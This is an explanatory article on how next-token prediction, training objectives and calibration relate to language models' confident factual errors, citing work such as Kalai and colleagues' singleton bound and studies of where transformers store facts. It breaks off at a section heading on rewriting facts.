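# Next-token prediction in large language models: what it explains about confident errors and what it does not

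## How a language model is trained and how it produces an answer

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions, translate and write software, and they sometimes state falsehoods in the same fluent prose as their correct answers. People often explain these errors by saying that the system "only predicts the next word". How much this explains depends on what the prediction consists of, how developers train the model, and what else happens between a user's question and the reply.

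Researchers treated language as a prediction problem long before today's language models existed. Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes a game in which a player guesses an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. After each wrong guess, the experimenter supplies the right letter, so the player always has the correct text so far. In one typical run the player got 89 of 129 letters right, and most of the misses fell at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. Between 1975 and 1985, Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM coined the term "language model" for programs that estimated the next word from counts of word sequences, as Jurafsky and Martin recount in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed doing the same job with a neural network, a large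 web of simple calculations with adjustable settings. The transformer, the network design behind most current models, followed in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build its increasingly large GPT models. GPT-2, in 2019, showed that a user could type a question and let the model continue the text, whereas earlier practice was to train a separate program for each task. GPT-3 came in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022.

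### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits text into tokens before the model receives it. In English most tokens are whole words, but other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin give a German title by Einstein whose 12 words become 27 tokens.

Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. If "all" comes next, the model then gives "the" 0.77. The probability that the text continues "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication, carried through from the first token to the last, gives the probability of an entire text:

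p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a token, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula is a rule of probability that holds for any text, so it doesn't limit what a model can use to calculate each factor. A model needs some arithmetic to predict the word after "The square root of 4 is", and it needs a fact about Virginia Woolf to finish "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is".

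An autoregressive model writes by working through these factors in order, choosing one token at a time and adding it to the text. Nearly every well-known chatbot works this way. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) tests eight systems that instead start from a corrupted or blanked-out passage and fill in many tokens at once over repeated passes, but it still describes autoregressive models as dominant.

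### What training rewards

The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, is close to Shannon's game. Developers gather a huge amount of text, most of it from the web, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's weights to raise that token's probability in that context. The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine its output. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

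The size of the nudge depends on a penalty, the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the training text reads "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 0.105 on that token. A model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, about forty times as much. The loss is zero when the right token has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. It does not depend on how the model spread the remaining probability over the wrong tokens. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the losses over a document add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole document. Lowering the average loss therefore makes the training text as a whole more probable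 under the model.

This penalty also discourages overconfidence. Suppose one token follows a phrase 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 receives an average penalty of 0.61. A model that assigns 0.99 to the more common token and 0.01 to the other averages 1.39, because it receives a large penalty whenever the less common token appears. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

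The pretraining loss does not measure whether text is true. Pretraining text carries no "true" or "false" labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, so the model gets only examples of fluent writing and has to approximate their overall distribution. Learning to predict a common false sentence lowers the loss just as learning to predict a common true one does. But most people who write about the capital of France get it right, so a model must favour "Paris" to predict their sentences well. The objective therefore rewards learning many facts, but only when they help predict what people have written.

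### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" The chat software places the question after a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the user does not normally see. Claude's system prompt is thousands of tokens long. The instructions, the question and any earlier turns of the conversation form the context, which is all the text the model can use while answering. Software then splits the context into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, perhaps 768 or 1,024, that represents its meaning. These lists pass through the layers of the network, which then produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

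At this point "Charles" should have a high probability, and "The" might too, since a reply could well begin "The author was". The software picks one token by a weighted random draw, which researchers call sampling. If it draws "Charles", it adds "Charles" to the end of the context and runs the model on the longer text, where "Darwin" is now the most likely continuation. The loop repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply.

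Jurafsky and Martin explain that always choosing the likeliest token would produce generic and often repetitive text, which is why the software draws tokens at random. But if it draws them strictly in proportion to their probabilities, it will pick an odd token often enough to spoil a sentence, because there are so many odd tokens, even though each is improbable. Developers adjust the balance with a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the software converts them to probabilities. In the textbook's four-word example, the top word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 100 all four words are equally likely. A low temperature makes answers more consistent but adds no information, so if the likeliest token is wrong, the model will produce the wrong answer more reliably.

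During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the real text that precedes it, even if its previous prediction was wrong. When it answers a question, it predicts from a context that includes the tokens it has already generated, along with any errors in them. This basic loop has no separate step in which software checks the finished sentence against a source.

Training sets a model's weights, and ordinary use does not change them. If a user mentions a sister in Oslo, that sentence enters the context and affects the predictions that follow without changing the weights. A user can also teach a model a new task by putting a few worked examples in the context. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lasts only while the examples stay there. It is lost when the conversation ends unless a memory function (software that saves notes and puts them back into the context later) restores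 it.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining alone produces a base model, not a chatbot. A base model continues text and may or may not do what the text asks. Early in the GPT series, OpenAI's researchers asked a base model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It replied with a similar instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since a list of exercises might well go on like that.

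Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages:

- Instruction tuning uses the same next-token loss on a collection of instructions paired with good responses. The software counts the loss only on the tokens of the response.
- Preference alignment uses pairs of answers to the same question. A person or another model picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more probable and answers like the rejected one less so.
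- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems that a program can mark, mostly mathematics and other formal reasoning. Training then favours whatever the model wrote on the way to a correct result.

The preference stage rewards the better of two answers, which may still be false. Jurafsky and Martin give an example, adapted from a widely used dataset, in which the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The answer preferred over a plain "Yes" first admits ignorance, then asserts that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies".

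After post-training, the model still writes one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect what raters preferred and what marking programs accepted, as well as what people tend to write. "Next-token prediction", which fully describes how a base model learned, therefore only partly describes how an assistant did.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. This reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, which join the context and influence what comes after. Developers also let models write actions such as a web search, which other software carries out before adding the result to the context. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a model has to name a device, other than the Apple Remote, that can control the program the remote was made for. The model searches for the remote, learns that the program was Front Row, finds no page under that name, tries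 "Front Row (software)" and then correctly answers that keyboard function keys can control it. The model wrote each step by predicting tokens, but the decisive fact came from a search result in the context, not from the weights.

### Hallucination and calibration

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots replied that it did not know or asked for more context.

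A plausible false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. The term covers invented acronyms, books and court cases, as well as mistakes about material in the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the correct answer is 1.

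Some researchers prefer the term "confabulation" to "hallucination". In medicine, a hallucination is a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking, and a language model completing a sentence perceives nothing. Confabulation comes from the study of memory disorders, where patients fill gaps in memory with invented but coherent stories without intending to deceive anyone. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued early on for confabulation as the more exact metaphor, and Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, makes the same case to clinicians. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also think the term fits better, but caution that only the behaviour is similar and the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

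"Confabulation" also has a drawback, because it covers fewer kinds of error. A model that repeats a popular misconception from its training data isn't filling a gap in its knowledge, and de Boer and colleagues would call it misinformed. The 2024 paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" even more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. In its example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, under identical instructions. Errors that stay the same across attempts probably have different causes from errors that change, so the distinction is worth keeping even when both are called hallucinations.

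Calibration is the agreement between the probability assigned to an outcome and how often that outcome occurs. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of a weather forecaster, taken from the statistician Philip Dawid. If it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecaster announced a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. Likewise, a language model is calibrated at 70% if about 70% of the answers to which it assigns that probability are right.

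Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A calibrated model can also produce many false statements. If it gives the correct birthday a probability of 0.7 and the software samples one date from its probabilities, the reply will be wrong three times in ten, and the wording may not show which replies are wrong. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because the cross-entropy loss favours probabilities that match frequencies. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem that links calibration to a minimum rate of error.

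Kalai and colleagues dispute the idea that these errors come from predicting one word at a time. They point out that people also speak one word at a time, and that their analysis applies to any model trained to match the distribution of text, in whatever order it writes. They attribute part of the problem to the tests developers use to judge finished models, most of which give more credit for a lucky guess than for an honest "I don't know". The remark that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" therefore conflates a training objective, a way of writing, and much that happens after pretraining.

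## Why predicting text produces false statements about rare facts

Suppose a base model has to continue the words "Adam Kalai's birthday is", and its training data never gave the date. Its best prediction spreads the probability evenly over 365 days, for an average cross-entropy loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. A model that put 99% of its probability on one arbitrary day would average about 10.5, because that day would almost always be wrong and the loss would then be large. Training therefore favours the even spread, which is calibrated and does not single out any date without evidence. But the user sees only one date, which the software draws from the spread and presents in an ordinary sentence. That date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

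Admitting ignorance would avoid the error, but the training loss may not favor it. If sentences of this kind always continue with a date in the training text, a model that moves half of its probability from dates to "unknown" raises its loss on each one by ln 2, about 0.69.

Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". The real date is in autumn. Three different dates are what one would expect from sampling a nearly flat distribution, but DeepSeek-V3 had already gone through post-training, so this isn't clean evidence of how a base model behaves.

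Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur across the training set. They also rarely get a country's capital wrong. No rule leads from "France" to "Paris", but the training text repeats each capital so often that the model can memorise it. An obscure birthday follows no pattern and is rarely repeated. Kalai and colleagues compare this to training an image classifier on photographs of pets. The classifier can learn to label cats and dogs, but if the labels are the animals' birthdays, it will make errors however advanced it is.

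### From generating text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem, which appears in their 2025 preprint and, with small changes, in the 2026 *Nature* paper. They compare producing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. They prove that a calibrated model must generate many errors if its probabilities do a poor job of separating valid texts from invalid ones. Statisticians have studied the causes of such misclassification for decades, and the theorem lets them apply that knowledge to errors in generated text.

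The judging job is the "is-it-valid" problem. Take all the plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, and divide them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. An answer of "I don't know" belongs to V. Then build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to any text. The rule is to label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it "error" otherwise. If the training distribution contains no errors, then for any language model:

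err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the judge labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, since there are many more ways to be wrong about a birthday than to be right.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Add up the probability the model gives them, add up the probability they have in the training distribution, and δ is the difference between the two totals.

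For example, if the fact is a single unseen birthday and "I don't know" is left out for now, V contains the one true date and E contains the 364 false ones. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge labels every date an error. That label is correct for the false dates and incorrect for the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date clears the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

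The proof splits the texts at the threshold. Above the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the errors it accepts. Errors make up half the test and are all equally likely, so each has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice that weight. So the model generates errors from this group at least twice as often as the judge wrongly accepts them in the test.

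Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. Twice their weight in the test equals the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold. The model's own probability there must be within δ of that share. Valid texts account for little of this probability, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each no more than 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. Adding the results for texts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

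### Why training keeps the model calibrated

The bound is weak if δ is large, so the argument depends on pretraining making δ small. Suppose a model places 80% of its probability on texts above the threshold, but such texts make up only 60% of the training distribution. Then δ is 0.2, and scaling down the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by one common factor, while scaling the others up to compensate, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the cross-entropy loss under this kind of rescaling, so if δ isn't zero, a simple rescaling would still lower the loss. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore finish training with a small δ, and measurements of GPT-4's base model fit that expectation.

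This is a weak kind of calibration. It concerns a single threshold, and even a model that gave every text the same probability would satisfy it perfectly. The theorem is stronger because it requires only this condition.

A model can avoid errors if it gives up calibration. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala noted that even a model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones can avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know" every time. In the birthday example, such a model makes no errors, but it puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the training text. Its δ is 1, and the theorem's bound drops below zero. A program that recites random training documents also makes no errors if the documents are accurate, but it gives every new document a probability of zero, so its loss on new text is infinite. Both programs are useless for predicting text,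 and pretraining steers away from them.

### Facts that appear only once

Getting a number from the theorem requires knowing the judge's error rate. For arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, we can calculate it by counting the questions whose answers never appeared in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call a fact arbitrary if all the possible answers were equally likely beforehand and the answers to other questions give no hint. Because the trained model cannot depend on answers missing from its training data, Kalai and colleagues treat the birthdays of unmentioned people, in the proof in their paper's supplement, as if they were picked at random after training. The judge can then do no better on average than a coin toss, so its expected error on unseen facts is one half. Its errors on these facts therefore contribute half the share of questions whose answers the model never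 saw, and the theorem's factor of 2 raises that to the whole share.

That share can't be counted from the dataset itself, but it can be estimated with a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next butterfly has a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet in the net. The reasoning is that exactly 20 of the 100 would have been new species if caught last, because their species don't occur among the other 99.

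For a language model, the corresponding number is the singleton rate: the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Imagine ten training examples that state birthdays, of which eight give Einstein's and two come from obituaries of different people. The singleton rate is 2 in 10, or 20%, even though two of the three people are singletons. For birthdays, the bound is then:

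err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. The 2 stands for the two valid replies to each question, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 is the number of wrong dates. The term with N allows for bad luck in which examples the training data happened to include. It shrinks slowly, as this calculation for a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero shows:

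| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

Both versions of the paper give a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. This rule leaves out corrections that barely change the result with 100 million examples but overwhelm it with 100,000. The 20% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any real training set.

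The researchers also prove that the bound is close to the best possible. They describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise guesses at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. All its errors are on people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text. It gets the singletons right because it needs to see an answer only once to memorise it, so the formula uses singletons only as an indication of how much is missing.

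Kalai and Vempala (2024) gave an earlier form of the singleton bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, without prompts or the option of abstaining. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. The general form of such a sentence is easy to predict, as is the word "sandwich" after "tuna", but nearly every sentence of this form that a model made up would be false. If half of all such sentences occur exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it generates.

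Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why a training set covering much of the web may still contain many facts that appear only once. First, developers remove duplicates from their data. Second, in many natural collections, a roughly constant fraction of items appears once however large the collection grows, because more data brings in more obscure items. Minutes of public meetings, for instance, contain many details that nobody writes down anywhere else.

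This account fits invented references less well. Publications are listed on their authors' websites and CVs, in indexes and in other papers, so few titles should appear only once in the training data. Yet fabricated articles and court cases are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause them. The *Nature* paper agrees that the singleton rate for references is probably low and suggests that the network may store titles poorly. Errors above a lower bound don't refute it, but the singleton rate doesn't explain these errors.

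### An experiment with films and biographies

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2024 version of the theorem on models whose training data they fully controlled. ("Monofact" is the earlier name for a singleton.) They started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They took IMDb film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and repeated the records to different degrees. They trained each model on 10,000 sampled records and had it generate 10,000 more. A generated record that paired a real actor with the wrong director counted as a hallucination.

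As the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed well below the monofact rate, which is possible under the theorem only if the models were miscalibrated. Miscalibration did rise with the monofact rate. The experiment therefore supports the claim that hallucination increases with the monofact rate, but not the rule of thumb that the two rates should be about equal.

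The second part of the experiment changed the models' calibration but not the facts. Miao and Kearns gave extra weight to a small part of the training data, which made the models overconfident about it. In some of the bigram runs, counting 312 of the 5,000 records one extra time halved the hallucination rate. The extra weight moves probability towards well-learned records and away from the long tail of uncertain ones, where true and false combinations look alike. So a model can hallucinate less because its calibration is worse, as the theorem predicts.

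They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. This is the paper's headline figure, but T5 is built differently from the models behind most chatbots. In the GPT-2 models, which are autoregressive, the same treatment made hallucination worse. Repetition helped them only at the start of training, when it cut hallucination by 8–10%. In the treated T5 model, accuracy on direct questions stopped improving, while under ordinary training it kept improving slowly.

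Miao and Kearns found that the exact weights of singletons and miscalibration varied a good deal with the model's type, size and data, so they treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effects and don't claim to have confirmed the formula. The facts they used were also highly structured, and they leave open whether the results apply to other kinds. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, initials and employers that match Kalai and Vempala. This doesn't count against the data, but a test by people not involved in the theory would be useful.

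### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that every training text is true, which no real training set satisfies. Kalai and colleagues chose this assumption to strengthen their argument, because if a model must make errors after reading only truths, then removing falsehoods from the data won't be enough to prevent them. They expect real data to produce more errors. They also expect more errors when a fact can be worded in several ways, and when users' questions don't follow the same distribution as the training examples. The theorem assumes that they do, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic.

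Other simplifications are harder to dismiss. Few facts are as arbitrary as the theorem requires. A name gives some indication of a person's country and generation, so a model can often do better than chance on a birthplace that was missing from its training data. The result therefore applies best to isolated details such as birthdays, and less well as facts become easier to infer from other facts. The framework also counts a text with any falsehood as an error, so a long biography with one wrong date scores the same as one that is entirely invented.

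The theorem is also about base models. Post-training can move a model away from the training distribution, and δ can then be large. The theorem is therefore consistent with a finished assistant declining to answer questions about obscure birthdays. Assistants' tendency to guess anyway is related to how developers grade them.

The two versions of the paper describe the source of the errors differently. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues stress that their result depends neither on training a model word by word nor on the transformer design. The *Nature* paper has a section called "Hallucination from next-word pretraining", which includes the caption "Next-word prediction creates statistical pressure towards hallucination." The bound involves only the probabilities of whole texts and doesn't depend on the order in which the words are written. It therefore doesn't show that choosing words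 one after another causes the errors, as someone who read only the *Nature* version might conclude. Kalai and Vempala had made the same point about their own version of the bound in 2024.

The *Nature* wording is still accurate about practice, since developers usually fit models to text by next-token prediction. But according to the theorem, errors about rare facts come from the fitting itself, whether or not the model predicts one word at a time. People who say that a chatbot errs because it "only predicts the next word" are therefore partly right about rare facts.

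### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a different argument to reach a broader conclusion, that any language model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate. It defines hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth" function that gives the right output for every input. Both the model and the function must be computable, meaning that a program could work out their outputs. The paper bases its conclusion on a proof that no language model can learn all computable functions.

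The argument is a diagonal one, of the kind mathematicians use to show that some infinite lists must be incomplete. We can number every possible language model and every possible question, and then define a ground truth that differs from the first model's answer to question one, the second model's answer to question two, and so on. Under that ground truth, every possible model answers at least one question incorrectly.

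The mathematics is sound, but the result explains little about the errors that users meet. It shows that every model fails on some input, but not how often failures occur or whether anyone would ever enter that input. Its definition of hallucination is also unusually strict. If the ground truth gives an answer, replying "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, just as an invented date would, because it differs from that answer.

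One reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), accepts that errors on some inputs are unavoidable but argues that enough good training data can make their probability negligible. This is compatible with the singleton bound, which falls towards zero as the singleton rate does. The practical disagreement is over whether real training data could ever be that complete, which looks unlikely for birthdays and meeting minutes.

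Kalai and colleagues reply differently, by describing a system that never hallucinates, made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers questions in the database, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and calculations, such as "3 + 8", and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that errors are inevitable only for base models. Despite the "must" in the title of their 2024 paper, Kalai and Vempala had already warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

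Such a system is far less useful than a chatbot, and other theorists have tried to work out what a useful one has to give up. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or fails to produce the full range of valid output. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) examines answering rather than learning. It considers when, for a given model and question, the step that combines information into an answer can't have all the desired properties at once.

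The claim that errors are "inevitable" can therefore mean several things. A calibrated base model will make errors about arbitrary facts it never saw, and every model is wrong about something if abstentions count as wrong. But a finished system does not have to state falsehoods when it lacks an answer.

### Errors with other causes

The is-it-valid theorem also covers some causes of error other than missing facts. For example, a model may be badly suited to a task even when the data contain everything it needs. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it can't use whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". If both openings are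 equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

Letter counting is a more recent example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and correctly counts one D. The two models probably had similar training data, so the failure came from how DeepSeek-V3 represented the word and used the information it had, rather than from a lack of information.

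False training text is the most familiar cause of false statements. A base model is likely to reproduce a conspiracy theory that appears many times in its training data. Repetition makes these errors more likely, whereas it makes errors about birthdays less likely. Post-training reduces some of the errors that come from false text, including common misconceptions.

Unfamiliar prompts cause errors too. The preprint's example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in the training data and which some models answer wrongly. Kalai and Vempala give the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. A base model will tend to continue it with names, because that is how such sentences continue. Other questions are too hard to compute. No efficient program can do better than guess at the decryption of a securely encrypted message,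 whatever its training data, so abstaining is the only reliable way to avoid an error.

### When the right answer is an unlikely text

In the birthday case, the model lacks the information it needs. Next-token training also affected performance on tasks where the question contains everything needed to work out the answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao, Friedman and colleagues (2023) proposed predicting where a language model will fail from the problem it was trained to solve. If that problem is predicting text from the internet, a model should do better when the task is common, when the input is probable text and when the correct output is probable text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

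One of these was decoding a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Hello" becomes "Uryyb". Shifting the letters back is no harder for a strange sentence than for an ordinary one, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

The theorem about rare facts doesn't cover this result, since the right answer is neither arbitrary nor missing. A more natural explanation is that the model combined the coded letters with its general expectations about English, and relied on those expectations where its handling of the letters was unreliable. This helps when the message is an ordinary sentence but produces fluent mistakes otherwise. The finding ties errors to the training objective more directly than the birthday example does, because the variable was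 how probable the answer was as text. But it doesn't show that left-to-right writing in particular is responsible either, despite the paper's title, since any model fitted to the distribution of text would acquire similar expectations.

McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was probable text. The comparison showed that training for reasoning can greatly reduce the effect without removing it, at least in o1. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages describe GPT-4 and o1 rather than current models.

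## How facts are held in a model's weights

The singleton bound concerns only the probabilities a model assigns, not how the network computes them. To continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model without a search tool has to get the city from its weights.

The claim that a language model has no store of truths is correct in several respects. The weights are a very large collection of numbers, not a list of statements. A developer can't look up what they contain about the Space Needle, when the model learned it or which web page it came from. Nothing in the weights marks a statement as true either, since the pretraining text had no such labels. The network also computes its answer again each time from the wording of the question instead of retrieving a finished sentence, so one way of asking where the Space Needle is may produce the right city and another a wrong one.

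Language models can store facts. Nothing in the words "Space Needle" indicates Seattle, so a model that reliably names the right city must hold the association somewhere. Researchers have traced how such associations produce an answer, and they can sometimes change the answer by editing the weights.

### From a name to an answer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Most layers have an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. One grid of weights compares the token's numbers with many patterns, then a second grid adds a stored set of numbers for each pattern that matches.

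In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories. Each key is a pattern, and its value is the set of numbers that the layer adds when the input matches that pattern. On this view, a match with "Space Needle" could add numbers that later make "Seattle" more probable.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for these memories. They ran the same prompt through the network three times, the first time normally. In the second run, they added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the normal run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that state had carried information about the city.

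They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. When they restored the two parts of the layers separately, the feed-forward part recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, while the attention part recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as they process the end of its name.

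*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how information moves from the name in a prompt to the answer. The study used about 1,200 facts for each of two models, GPT-2 and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", and the answer was "Apple".

Recall begins at the last token of the subject's name, where the early feed-forward layers add information about the subject. Geva and colleagues converted the model's internal values at that token into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early feed-forward layers cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

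Meanwhile, attention carries the rest of the question ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In later layers, attention at that token extracts the attribute that fits the question from the subject's numbers. When the researchers blocked attention from the last token to the subject in those layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%.

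In 68.2% of the GPT-2 cases, the word that attention favoured most in at least one layer was the model's final answer. Just before that, the same word ranked about 1,000th on average among the words favoured at the subject's name. The network therefore gathers many associations with Beats Music, most of them irrelevant to the question, and attention selects "Apple" from them.

Feed-forward layers are an important place for facts in several older models, but not the only possible one. Geva and colleagues found that attention also stores facts. When attention extracted the answer, the weights of an attention component already linked the subject to that answer in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early feed-forward layers in GPT-style models but found that models based on Alibaba's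 Qwen hold facts more in attention. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models with no feed-forward layers, and with enough repetition these stored nearly as much per weight as ordinary models. Geva and colleagues studied only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results don't show where recall fails when a model gets a fact wrong.

### Rewriting a fact

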